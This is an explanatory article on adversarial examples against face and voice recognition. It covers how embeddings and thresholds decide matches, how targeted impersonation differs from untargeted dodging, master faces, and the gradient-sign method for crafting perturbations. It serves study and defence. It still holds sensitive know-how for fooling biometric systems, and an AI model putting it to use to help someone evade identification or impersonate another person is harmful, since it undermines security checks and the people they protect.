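# Targeted and untargeted adversarial examples against biometric systems, and why people miss the changes

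## How does a biometric system decide who someone is, and what is an adversarial example?

Biometric systems recognise people by a trait such as a face, a voice or a fingerprint. They unlock phones, check travellers against their passports and search police databases for a face from a camera. Most current face and voice systems use a machine-learning model to turn a sample of the trait into a list of numbers, and they compare these lists rather than the pictures or recordings themselves. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make such a model decide wrongly. The alteration can be small enough that a person mistakes the altered picture or recording for the original. An attacker may want the system to miss someone (an untargeted attack) or to mistake them for a particular other person (a targeted attack). What each attack requires depends on how the system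 turns a sample into a decision.

### From a photograph to a score

*Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026) traces how a typical system built on ArcFace, a widely used face-recognition method, reduces a camera frame of about two million pixel values to a single score. First a detector finds the face and marks five landmarks: the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The software then rotates, scales and shifts the picture until those points lie as close as possible to fixed positions, and cuts out a square of 112 by 112 pixels, or 12,544 in all. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) describes detection, alignment and cropping as the standard front end of deployed systems. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) reports that adding alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet,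 an influential early model, from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removes about two thirds of its errors.

The aligned square goes into a neural network, which outputs the embedding. In this case, the embedding is a list of 512 numbers, about one for every 25 pixels of the square. During training, the network's developers adjust its weights so that photographs of the same person give embeddings close together and photographs of different people give embeddings far apart. FaceNet's training enforces a minimum gap in ordinary distance between same-person and different-person pairs, while ArcFace's enforces a gap in angle. Training controls only how embeddings are placed relative to one another, so no single number has to represent a nameable feature, such as the width of a nose.

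When a person enrols, the system stores their embedding as a template. An embedding of 512 numbers takes up about two kilobytes at four bytes a number, but templates have no common format. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) reports template sizes from under 100 bytes to more than four kilobytes for commercial algorithms tested at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

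At the next visit the system computes a fresh embedding and measures how similar it is to the template. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists when one treats them as arrows from the same origin:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. Scores run from −1 to 1. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, the template were $a=(3,4)$ and the fresh embedding were $b=(4,3)$. The top is then $3\cdot4+4\cdot3=24$. Each arrow has length $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$, so the similarity is $24/25=0.96$. A different face with the embedding $(4,-3)$ would score $(12-12)/25=0$, because its arrow is at a right angle to the template. Doubling every number in $b$ would not change the score, which depends only on the directions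 of the arrows.

A system needs a threshold to turn a score into a decision, and the same score can mean different things in different systems. The surveillance software in *City Sentinel* (2026) declares a match above 0.35, while the missing-person search in *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026) requires more than 0.72, although both use ArcFace networks and cosine similarity. Parlayıcı and colleagues write that a threshold belongs to a distribution of scores. That distribution shifts with the network, the cameras and how the software crops the face, so a threshold that suits one system may be badly wrong for another.

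### Three ways to decide

Suppose a door system has three enrolled people, Ana, Ben and Chloe, and a threshold of 0.50. A stranger's face scores 0.12 against Ana's template, 0.31 against Ben's and 0.05 against Chloe's.

In verification, the visitor claims an identity, and the system compares the fresh sample only with the template stored for that identity. It accepts the claim when the similarity score $s$ is above the threshold $\tau$. The stranger who claims to be Ben scores 0.31, so the system rejects the claim. Phone unlocking and passport gates work this way, and so does a bank that checks a caller's voice against the account holder's.

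In identification, the person makes no claim about who they are. The system compares the sample with every template in its gallery (the set of enrolled people), and if the designers assume that everyone who appears is enrolled, it returns the person with the highest score. Researchers call this closed-set identification. Under this rule, the system identifies the stranger as Ben, because the score of 0.31 is poor but higher than the other two, and the rule cannot return "nobody". Many laboratory experiments use this rule because it turns recognition into an ordinary classification problem with a fixed list of labels.

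Open-set identification adds the missing answer. The system finds the highest score and then checks it against the threshold:

$$\text{output}=\begin{cases}\arg\max_i s_i & \text{if } \max_i s_i>\tau\\ \text{no match} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score against the $i$-th template, and $\arg\max$ picks the person with the highest score. The stranger gets "no match". This is the rule for a watchlist, where most people who pass the camera should not set off an alarm.

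Police investigators often use a looser method. Grother and colleagues describe searches with a threshold of zero, in which the software returns a fixed-length list of candidates and a human examiner always reviews it. If the person in the photograph has never enrolled, the software still returns a full list, so on its own it gives a false positive every time. The examiner, rather than a threshold, decides whether any candidate is a match.

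### Two kinds of error, one threshold

Verification can fail in two ways. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two samples of the same person that the system rejects. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between samples of different people that it accepts. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR.

An invented example shows the trade-off. Ten same-person comparisons score 0.82, 0.77, 0.74, 0.71, 0.66, 0.63, 0.58, 0.52, 0.44 and 0.36. Ten different-person comparisons score 0.48, 0.41, 0.33, 0.27, 0.22, 0.18, 0.12, 0.08, 0.03 and −0.05.

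| Threshold | False non-match rate | False match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0% | 30% |
| 0.40 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.50 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.70 | 60% | 0% |

No threshold brings both rates to zero, because the lowest same-person score (0.36) is below the highest different-person score (0.48). Accuracy therefore has to be reported as both rates together. For example, in a NIST fingerprint test finished in April 2026, an algorithm from the company IDEMIA had an FNMR of 0.00177 on single fingers with the FMR held to at most one in 10,000. Measuring rates that low takes many comparisons. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* bases its threshold of 0.72 on 200 pairs, which is enough to roughly balance misses against false alarms but far too few to show a false match rate of one in a thousand.

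In a one-to-many search the false matches pile up, since every template in the gallery is another chance for one. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) gives the arithmetic for a gallery of $N$ people. The false positive identification rate (FPIR), which is the chance that a search for someone not enrolled returns anybody at all, is

$$\text{FPIR}=1-(1-\text{FMR})^N$$

When the FMR is far below $1/N$, this is close to $N\cdot\text{FMR}$. With an FMR of one in a million, about 1% of such searches give a false alarm in a gallery of 10,000 people, and about 63% do in a gallery of a million. The formula covers most search algorithms, but a significant minority adjust their scores so that the false alarm rate stays flat as the gallery grows.

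Operators of large galleries are therefore under pressure to set strict thresholds, which make the system miss more of the people it should recognise. In the 2021 tests by Grother and colleagues, the best algorithms searched 12 million people and failed to put the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches. When the testers limited false positives to one in a thousand searches for people not enrolled, the two most accurate algorithms missed between 3% and 5% of enrolled people. Those figures are five years old and today's algorithms may well do better, but a stricter threshold still means more misses. An operator who sets a threshold is choosing which error to tolerate, and that choice also affects an attacker's chances of success.

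### The adversarial example

The errors counted so far are accidental. Grother and colleagues trace them to ageing, injury, poor image quality, twins and lookalikes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately built to produce an error.

The term "adversarial example" dates from 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues published *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that an image-recognition network classified correctly and searched for the smallest pixel changes that would make the network misclassify them. They succeeded with every image they tried. In one set, the network labelled every altered image "ostrich". The average change was 0.0065 on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. A later review, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), credits the group with discovering and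 naming the phenomenon. That is fair for deep neural networks, but people had already been editing inputs to get past other learned classifiers. By 2004, spammers were adding innocent words to their messages to get through filters.

These changes come from a search, whereas ordinary noise is random. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to images of handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. They then computed changes about one sixteenth as large for a particular small network, which got none right.

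Let $x$ be the original input, written as a list of pixel values (or sound samples, for a recording), and let $x'$ be the altered one. The perturbation is the difference, $r=x'-x$, in the notation of *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). If the system decides correctly on $x$ and wrongly on $x'$, and someone chose $r$ to cause the error, then $x'$ is an adversarial example. Kilany and Mahfouz define the term similarly, as an input deliberately altered to mislead a model. The definition doesn't limit the size of $r$, so an attacker could satisfy it by replacing the whole photograph with somebody else's. Experimenters therefore add their own limit, which requires a measure of size.

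### Measuring a perturbation

Three measures are common. The $L_0$ measure counts how many pixels changed. The literature calls it a norm, although mathematically it is not a true one. The $L_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel.

Take an image of four grey pixels with the values (100, 150, 200, 50), on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and alter it in three different ways:

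| Altered image | Perturbation | $L_0$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (104, 150, 197, 50) | (4, 0, −3, 0) | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| (103, 147, 203, 47) | (3, −3, 3, −3) | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| (100, 150, 200, 62) | (0, 0, 0, 12) | 1 | 12 | 12 |

Which row has the smallest change depends on the norm. The last row is smallest by $L_0$, because only one pixel changes, though it changes a lot. The middle row is smallest by $L_\infty$, because every pixel changes only slightly. The first row is smallest by $L_2$. "A small perturbation" therefore means little unless the reader knows which norm the experimenter used, and whether any of the three matches what people see is a separate question. Some papers also average the change over the pixels. The distortion that Szegedy and colleagues report for their digits is the $L_2$ norm divided by the square root of the number of pixels, which for the first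 row would be $5/\sqrt{4}=2.5$.

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest perturbation size the experimenter allows, so $\|r\|\le\varepsilon$ in the stated norm. An $L_\infty$ budget of 4 allows the first two rows but not the third, and an $L_2$ budget of 5 allows only the first. Papers often rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and write the budget as a fraction of 255. Parlayıcı and colleagues, who study perturbations that people add to their own photographs to avoid recognition, use an $L_\infty$ budget of 16/255 in most of their experiments and also vary it from 8/255 to 32/255. At 16/255, every value in the image can move up or down by up to 16 of the 255 steps.

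A budget in one norm has no simple equivalent in another. An aligned colour face has 12,544 pixels with three values each, or 37,632 values in total. If every value changes by 16, the largest single change is 16, but the $L_2$ norm of the whole perturbation is about 3,100. The size of a perturbation also depends on where in the process it is measured. Experimenters usually state the budget for the photograph, but the system then detects, aligns and crops the face, and resampling the picture changes the perturbation before it reaches the network.

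### What the attacker knows

Experiments also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and architecture, and can calculate exactly how the output responds to a change in any pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither. Some black-box attackers submit inputs to the system and observe the outputs. Others build the perturbation on a different model that they have full access to, and rely on it also working against the target system. Kilany and Mahfouz note that companies rarely publish their models' parameters, which makes the black-box setting more realistic for a commercial product.

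The second black-box strategy depends on transfer, which occurs when a perturbation made to fool one model also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues measured it in their first paper on the subject. They trained six models to read handwritten digits, altered images to fool each one, and tested those images on the other five. The images always fooled the model they were made for, but caused errors in anywhere from 2% to 87.1% of cases on another model, counting any wrong digit as an error. An attack that always succeeds in a white-box test may therefore do very little against a different model.

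Face-recognition researchers now have a standard version of this test, which Parlayıcı and colleagues also use. They take four well-known recognition networks, compute the perturbation on three and try it on the fourth, repeating the process until each network has been the unseen target. The test is black-box in that the perturbation is computed without using the fourth network's parameters. It is still easier than attacking a commercial product would be, because all four are familiar research models.

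### Related attacks

Several other attacks on biometric systems get confused with adversarial examples. In a presentation attack, or spoof, someone holds a photograph of another person up to the camera or wears a mask of their face. This works by copying the other person's appearance rather than by exploiting how a model responds to particular pixels. A deepfake is a face or voice that a generative model has synthesised or swapped in, and it is meant to look or sound like the person to both humans and machines. A morphed passport photo blends two people's faces so that both can match it and share the document. Poisoned training data corrupts the model, whereas an adversarial example changes only the input.

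Spoofing and adversarial examples can overlap. Kilany and Mahfouz list eyeglasses among the tools of spoofing, but glasses printed with a pattern computed to fool a recognition model also fit the definition of an adversarial example, even though anyone can see the glasses.

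## What separates a targeted attack from an untargeted one?

An untargeted attack succeeds if the system's output is wrong in any way, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the output is the one the attacker chose. For *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) printed eyeglass frames that fooled face-recognition networks. They call the untargeted goal dodging, in which the attacker wants to be taken for anyone else, and the targeted goal impersonation, in which she wants to be taken for a particular person.

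In a system that returns the best match from a list, impersonation is dodging with an extra condition, so it is at least as hard. This doesn't hold for a system that checks a claimed identity against a threshold, as phones and passport gates do.

### When the system returns the highest score

In closed-set identification the system returns $C(x)=\arg\max_i s_i(x)$, where $s_i(x)$ is the score of the input $x$ against person $i$. Let $y$ be the person who is really in the photograph, and suppose the system gets the original right, so that $C(x)=y$. For a perturbation $r$ within the budget, $\|r\|\le\varepsilon$, the two goals are

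$$\text{untargeted: } C(x+r)\neq y \qquad\qquad \text{targeted at } t\neq y:\ C(x+r)=t$$

If the system did not have to classify the original image correctly, an attacker facing a classifier that is 80% accurate would not need to change 20% of the images, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out.

The door system gives a photograph of Ana a score for each of Ana, Ben and Chloe. An untargeted attack succeeds once Ben's or Chloe's score exceeds Ana's. An attack targeted at Ben succeeds only once Ben's score exceeds both Ana's and Chloe's.

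The proof that targeted success implies untargeted success is short. If $r$ makes the system return $t$, and $t$ is not $y$, then the system has not returned $y$. So every perturbation that achieves a targeted goal also achieves the untargeted one. Now let $\delta_t$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the system return $t$, and $\delta$ the size of the smallest one that makes it return anybody except $y$. Any wrong answer has to be some particular person, so

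$$\delta=\min_{i\neq y}\delta_i\le\delta_t\quad\text{for every } t\neq y$$

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are the only people enrolled in a biometric system. If it takes a perturbation of size 5 to make the system identify Ana as Ben, and one of size 8 to make it identify her as Chloe, the smallest untargeted perturbation has size 5, because either wrong answer is enough. With only two people enrolled, there is only one wrong answer, so targeted and untargeted attacks have the same goal.

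*Adversarial Ink* (2023) implements the formula by attacking every wrong class in turn and keeping the smallest perturbation. For handwritten threes, the wrong class that needed the smallest perturbation was five in 57% of cases with one of its algorithms and 48% with another. Results for targeted attacks depend heavily on how the target is chosen. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* calls choosing the easiest target the best case, and also reports an average case, with a random target, and a worst case, with the target that was hardest to reach.

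The inequality concerns the smallest perturbations that exist. A search algorithm can miss them, so an experiment could still find a smaller targeted perturbation than untargeted one. The inequality also doesn't determine how large the gap between the two minimums is. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) addresses that question, first separating three probabilities that people could all call the targeted risk. In biometric terms, they are the chance of turning people like Ana into Ben, the chance of turning anyone into Ben, and the average chance over all pairs of people. If Ben is easy to impersonate, the chance of turning anyone into Ben will be high, but the average over all pairs will barely change.

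A defender who proves that no perturbation within the budget can change the correct answer has also proved that none can produce a chosen wrong answer. *TransferBreaker* (2026) makes this point about speech transcription but doesn't offer such a guarantee itself.

Researchers disagree about which kind of attack is "stronger" because they use the word in two senses. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* calls untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful". *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (2021) takes the opposite view, because untargeted attacks lowered the accuracy of its classifiers much more than targeted ones did. A targeted attack gives the attacker more control over the output, but fewer perturbations within a given budget achieve it because it requires a specific output.

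The proof relies only on the system giving a single answer, so it also holds for open-set identification, where "no match" is another possible output. If a watchlist system returns only Ben's name for Ana's altered photograph, it hasn't returned Ana's.

### When the system checks a claim against a threshold

A verifier doesn't choose between people. If the same sample arrives twice under different names, it makes two separate comparisons. *Flux-Guard* (2026) accordingly writes two conditions for impersonation: in verification the victim's score has to reach the threshold, and in identification it has to be the highest. For an attacker $a$, a victim $v$ and a threshold $\tau$, the goals in verification are

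$$\text{impersonation: } s_v(x+r)>\tau \qquad\qquad \text{dodging: } s_a(x+r)\le\tau$$

The impersonation condition doesn't include the attacker's own score, so an altered photograph can raise the victim's score above the threshold while the attacker's score stays above it too.

Two dimensions are enough to show this, although real embeddings have hundreds. Suppose Ana, the attacker, has a template at 0° and Ben, the victim, has one at 90°. The verifier's threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.40, so it accepts any embedding less than 66.4° from the template. Ana's unaltered photograph lands on her own template, and she then rotates its embedding towards Ben's. After a rotation of $\theta$, the embedding's similarity to her template is $\cos\theta$ and its similarity to Ben's is $\cos(90°-\theta)$.

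| Rotation towards Ben | Score against Ana | Score against Ben | Accepted as Ana? | Accepted as Ben? | Top match of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | yes | no | Ana |
| 20° | 0.94 | 0.34 | yes | no | Ana |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 | yes | yes | Ana |
| 50° | 0.64 | 0.77 | yes | yes | Ben |
| 70° | 0.34 | 0.94 | no | yes | Ben |
| −70° (away from Ben) | 0.34 | −0.94 | no | no | Ana |

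Ana starts to pass as Ben just after 23.6°, which is 90° minus 66.4°. Her own score is still 0.92 at that point, so the verifier would also accept her as herself. A search that returns the better match of the two would return Ben only after 45°, and Ana stops matching her own template only after 66.4°. In verification, then, the targeted attack needs about a third of the rotation that the untargeted attack needs, which is the reverse of the order in the closed-set proof.

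The bottom row shows the opposite mismatch. Ana has dodged the verifier, but a closed-set search would still return her name because her score, though poor, is better than Ben's.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, call an image that matches two identities a multi-identity sample. They report finding these even among unaltered face images. When they made impersonation examples with earlier attack methods, most that succeeded on an unseen model failed to dodge it, meaning the model still matched them to the attacker. Their explanation is that every comparison has two boundaries, one around the attacker and one around the victim. An attack designed only to impersonate tends to stop near the victim's boundary, which may be well inside the attacker's.

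This matters to people who alter their own photographs so that strangers can't look them up. *Flux-Guard* and several similar tools make the photograph match somebody else. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) objects that the real person may still be among the two closest matches, so anyone who checks both can find them. *Controllable Adversarial Makeup for Privacy via Text-Guided Diffusion* (2025) argues on similar grounds that researchers should judge such tools by dodging, which means preventing a match with the real person. Both are right if the aim is not to be found, because matching a stranger doesn't protect someone whose photograph still matches them too.

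Some work still assumes that impersonation includes dodging. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) describes dodging as only trying to avoid detection, and impersonation as also targeting a specific identity. That description fits a system that assigns each face a single identity, but not a verifier.

### The rule for any two people

Let $\varphi$ be the angle between the attacker's template and the victim's, and let $\alpha=\arccos\tau$ be the threshold angle, which is 66.4° in the example. The attacker's embedding starts at her own template and moves through an angle $\theta$. Angles between directions obey the triangle inequality, so the embedding is still at least $\varphi-\theta$ away from the victim's template. The verifier accepts it as the victim only if it is less than $\alpha$ away. Impersonation therefore requires

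$$\theta>\varphi-\alpha$$

and moving straight towards the victim's template achieves it with no more than that. Dodging requires $\theta\ge\alpha$ in whatever direction the embedding moves. Overtaking the attacker's own score in a two-person search requires $\theta>\varphi/2$, which is always halfway between $\varphi-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. The triangle inequality holds in any number of dimensions, so the rule does too. If $\varphi$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the two people already match and the impersonator needs no perturbation, as can happen with twins.

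Impersonation takes less movement than dodging when $\varphi-\alpha<\alpha$, that is, when $\varphi<2\alpha$. Only under this same condition do the regions that the verifier accepts around the two templates overlap, so that one embedding can match both people. An attacker who wants to pass as the victim and also stop matching herself needs to move through the larger of $\varphi-\alpha$ and $\alpha$.

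A stricter threshold makes $\alpha$ smaller, which makes dodging easier and impersonation harder. With a threshold of 0.72 and templates at a right angle, impersonation takes 46.1° and dodging takes 43.9°, so dodging becomes the easier attack.

One limit of the rule is that it assumes the unaltered photograph matches the template exactly, when real photographs are some distance from it. Suppose Ana's fresh photograph scores 0.80 against her own template, an angle of 36.9°, and still scores 0 against Ben's. At the threshold of 0.40, she then needs to move only about 30° further from her template to dodge, but impersonating Ben still takes 23.6°. If the photograph is poor enough to score 0.70, dodging takes about 21° and becomes the shorter move.

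Angles between embeddings also don't measure the size of pixel changes. The network converts pixels into an embedding through many nonlinear steps, so the same pixel budget might rotate the embedding by 30° in one direction and by 5° in another. A dodger can use whichever direction needs the least pixel change, as long as it leads away from her template. An impersonator has to end up near one particular template, which may take more pixel change even when the angle is smaller. The geometry proves that impersonation can succeed without dodging, but it doesn't show which goal takes the smaller perturbation of a real photograph.

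### A verifier has only one wrong answer

When a biometric system checks a claimed identity, it answers yes or no, so each comparison has only one possible wrong answer. If Ana claims to be Ana, the wrong answer is no, and if she claims to be Ben, it is yes. An attacker therefore chooses her target earlier, when she decides which pair of samples to attack, rather than from among several wrong answers.

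*Interpretable Spectrum Transformation Attacks to Speaker Recognition* (Yao, Luo and Zhang, 2023) defines the two attacks by whether the recordings being compared come from the same speaker. Its untargeted attack makes the system reject two recordings of one speaker, while its targeted attack makes the system match recordings of two different speakers. The terms are confusing because voice researchers call a same-speaker comparison a "target trial", so the untargeted attack is the one that works on target trials. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) gives other names that some people use, false positive attack for the targeted kind and false negative attack for the untargeted kind. In verification, these correspond to the false matches and false non-matches that happen without an attacker.

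Other researchers start from the same yes-or-no answer and drop the distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems*, count every attack on a verifier as targeted. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Real Bob?*, treat the two kinds as identical in verification, because their attacker always wants the verifier to answer yes. They therefore remove eight duplicates from the 48 scenarios they get by combining attack goals, genders, recognition tasks and other conditions. An attacker who wants the verifier to answer no has a different task, as the angles show.

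*Security Matters* (2018) finds a similar pattern in network security, where a detector often has only two possible outputs, so an attacker has no choice of wrong output. It also records an older meaning of "targeted", which was attacking a particular input rather than trying to produce a particular output.

*Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (Nazari, Branco and Jourdan, 2023) compactly defines the two goals in verification. Image A impersonates image B if the distance between their embeddings is at most the threshold, and otherwise A dodges B. This correctly makes the goal a property of a pair of images, but it leaves out who is in them. By this definition, two ordinary photographs of Ana impersonate each other, and an ordinary photograph of Ana dodges one of Ben. To describe an attack, the definition must also require that the images show different people in an impersonation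 and the same person in a dodge.

### Goals between "anyone" and "one person"

The stranger from the door example scored 0.12 against Ana, 0.31 against Ben and 0.05 against Chloe, and the threshold is 0.50. If the door opens for all three, he only needs to get one score above 0.50, and he can choose whichever is easiest to raise. If he wants something that only Chloe may use, he has to raise her score from 0.05 to above both the threshold and the other two scores. *AS2T* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a voice-controlled home where the whole family can operate some appliances but only certain members, such as the parents, can operate others.

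The correct output for the stranger is "no match", so an attack that gets him accepted as any enrolled person counts as an untargeted success under the general definition. It isn't dodging, because he has no enrolled identity to escape. Likewise, Sharif and colleagues could test dodging only on people the network was trained to recognize, because a system that has to name somebody will misidentify a stranger every time.

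*Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) gives a definition that covers such cases. The attacker chooses a set $T$ of acceptable wrong outputs and succeeds if $C(x+r)\in T$. The attack is targeted if $T$ contains one person and untargeted if it contains every wrong output. The closed-set proof still applies, so adding people to $T$ can reduce the smallest perturbation needed but never increase it. For the stranger at the door, $T$ is Ana, Ben and Chloe. For a suspect who would accept being mistaken for any non-suspect, $T$ is every enrolled person except the suspects.

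In a harder version of dodging, which *Security Matters* credits to Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, the attacker must push the correct answer out of the top $k$ results. This goal fits police searches in which an examiner reviews a fixed-length list of candidates. If the list has 50 places, a suspect has to fall below fiftieth, not just out of first, to keep the examiner from seeing her name. Someone who wants the examiner to consider an innocent person has an easier task, because that person can appear anywhere on the list.

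Some attackers want two things at once. Nazari and colleagues describe a wanted criminal who applies online for a licence under another person's identity and doesn't want the system to recognise his own face. They define a general attack with two sets of face images. The attacker tries to match as many images as possible in the MatchSet and as few as possible in the DodgeSet. Each set can be empty or hold one identity or several, which gives nine combinations:

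- Ordinary dodging has an empty MatchSet and only the attacker in the DodgeSet.
- Ordinary impersonation has only the victim in the MatchSet and an empty DodgeSet.
- The licence applicant puts the victim in the MatchSet and himself in the DodgeSet.
- With both sets empty nothing is at stake, and any valid photograph succeeds.

Their formal definition requires at least one image in the MatchSet, which would exclude ordinary dodging, but their list of nine includes it. A larger DodgeSet can also be useful. They mention a lawyer whose firm was representing clients in a lawsuit against a company, which allegedly used face recognition to keep her out of its venues for that reason. She would put her colleagues into the DodgeSet along with herself, since being mistaken for one of them would also get her turned away.

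In the plane, Ana achieves the licence applicant's goal at 70°, where the verifier accepts her as Ben (impersonation) and rejects her as herself (dodging). At 30°, she already impersonates Ben but doesn't achieve the goal, because the verifier still accepts her as herself.

The MatchSet can also include a whole population. A master face or master voice is a sample made to match as many people as possible, so an attacker could use one to unlock a phone found on the street without knowing whose it is. In *Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification*, Marras, Korus and colleagues (2022) search for the recording that the largest expected share of users' verifiers would accept. The idea builds on differences among ordinary people. Biometrics researchers use the term "wolves" for people who match others unusually often and "lambs" for people who are unusually easy to match.

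The natural measure for this goal is the impersonation rate, the share of enrolled people whom at least one of the attacker's samples matches. Suppose one master face opens the first and third of five people's phones, and another opens the third and fourth. Together they have an impersonation rate of three in five. The rate should be read together with the number of attempts allowed. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) allows 5, 10 or 30, to reflect the limits that real systems set.

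A master face doesn't fit either standard definition well. Every success is an impersonation, because the verifier accepts the attacker as somebody else, but the attacker hasn't chosen the victim and may never learn who it was. Marras and colleagues call their attack untargeted and warn that their use of the term differs fundamentally from the usual machine-learning sense, in which the attacker wants to avoid being recognised as a particular person.

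### "Untargeted" in speaker recognition

The same word therefore covers opposite outcomes, and the confusion is worst in research on voices. For example, suppose Ben is enrolled in a system, someone alters a recording of his voice, and the system rejects the recording.

Yao and colleagues count this as an untargeted success in verification. Chen and colleagues (2022) count it as a targeted one, because they treat "imposter" as an output that an attacker can choose. An attacker who wants to keep Ben out of a service that every enrolled person shares needs that output, because a system that mistook him for Chloe would still let him in. Cai, Doshi and Valle (2018), in *Attacking Speaker Recognition with Deep Generative Models*, would count the event as a failure, because their untargeted attacker wants the classifier to name some speaker confidently rather than choose its rejection class, "other".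 They point out that under this definition a targeted success is always an untargeted one too.

| Work | An untargeted attack succeeds if the system … | Ben's altered voice is rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | confidently names any speaker | failure |
| Chen and colleagues, 2019 | accepts the voice as any enrolled speaker | failure |
| Chen and colleagues, 2022 | accepts the voice as any enrolled speaker | targeted success |
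| Lan and colleagues | fails to identify the speaker, or names someone else | untargeted success in identification, targeted in verification |
| Marras and colleagues | accepts the voice for many unknown users | failure |
| Yao and colleagues | rejects a genuine speaker (in verification) | untargeted success |

Even a single paper can use more than one rule for when an untargeted attack succeeds. Chen and colleagues (2019) count an attack on closed-set identification as successful when the system doesn't name the true speaker, and one on open-set identification as successful when the system doesn't reject the voice. Lan and colleagues include a failure to identify the speaker in their definition, but their success rate for untargeted attacks counts only the recordings that the system attributes to someone else. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) studies verification, where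 the system doesn't name speakers, but defines an untargeted attack as one that gets the speaker taken for any other identity.

In their survey of face verification, Kilany and Mahfouz list targeted and non-targeted attacks as one pair of terms, and impersonation and obfuscation (their word for dodging) as another. Keeping the pairs separate is useful because an impersonation can also be untargeted, as when a stranger gets through a door because the system accepts them as someone, no matter who.

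## How is a perturbation found, and what does the goal change?

A white-box attacker can work out which way to change each pixel to help her attack. Her goal determines which output she tracks and whether she tries to raise or lower it. The goal can also affect where her search can start.

### The gradient

Suppose a tiny image has three pixels. Brightening the first by one step raises a score by 0.02, brightening the second lowers it by 0.01, and brightening the third raises it by 0.005. The list of these rates, (0.02, −0.01, 0.005), is the gradient of the score with respect to the input, written $\nabla s(x)$. For an aligned colour face the list has 37,632 entries. As long as the perturbation $r$ is small,

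$$s(x+r)\approx s(x)+r\cdot\nabla s(x)$$

The perturbation (4, −4, 4) should therefore raise the score by about 0.08 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.14. The perturbation (4, 4, 4) is just as large by the usual norms, but it raises the score by only about 0.06, because increasing the second pixel lowers the score.

Backpropagation computes every entry of the gradient in one backward pass through the network. Developers use this algorithm in training to adjust the network's weights, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses it to adjust the image.

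### The objective for each goal

Many closed-set systems use the softmax function $p_i=e^{s_i}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$ to convert the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The loss on person $i$ is $L_i(x)=-\log p_i(x)$, which is close to zero when the system is nearly certain that the face is person $i$ and grows as that probability falls. In the two attacks by Sharif and colleagues, the dodger raises the loss on her own identity, and the impersonator lowers the loss on the target's.

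A verifier uses embeddings instead of class probabilities. *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness on Face Recognition* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) defines both goals using the squared distance between embeddings. A dodging attack maximises the distance between the altered photograph and another photograph of the same person, while an impersonation attack minimises the distance to a photograph of somebody else. For embeddings $a$ and $b$ of length one, the squared distance equals $2-2\cos(a,b)$, so a larger distance always means a lower cosine similarity.

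With $y$ for the true person, $t$ for the target, and $s_a$ and $s_v$ for the similarity to the attacker's and the victim's templates, the objectives are:

| The model outputs | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | raise $L_y(x+r)$ | lower $L_t(x+r)$ |
| Embeddings | lower $s_a(x+r)$ | raise $s_v(x+r)$ |

The impersonation objective for embeddings leaves out the attacker's own template, so nothing in the search pushes her score against that template below the threshold. This helps explain why, in *Controllable Adversarial Makeup for Privacy via Text-Guided Diffusion*, privacy tools built to impersonate gave only weak protection when tested on dodging.

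### One signed step

The simplest search takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel value by the whole budget $\varepsilon$ and uses the gradient only to choose between up and down:

$$\text{untargeted: } x'=x+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla L_y(x)) \qquad \text{targeted: } x'=x-\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla L_t(x))$$

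The sign function replaces each positive entry with 1 and each negative entry with −1, and leaves zeros unchanged. The untargeted formula has a plus because the attacker wants to raise the loss on the true person, and the targeted formula has a minus because she wants to lower the loss on the target.

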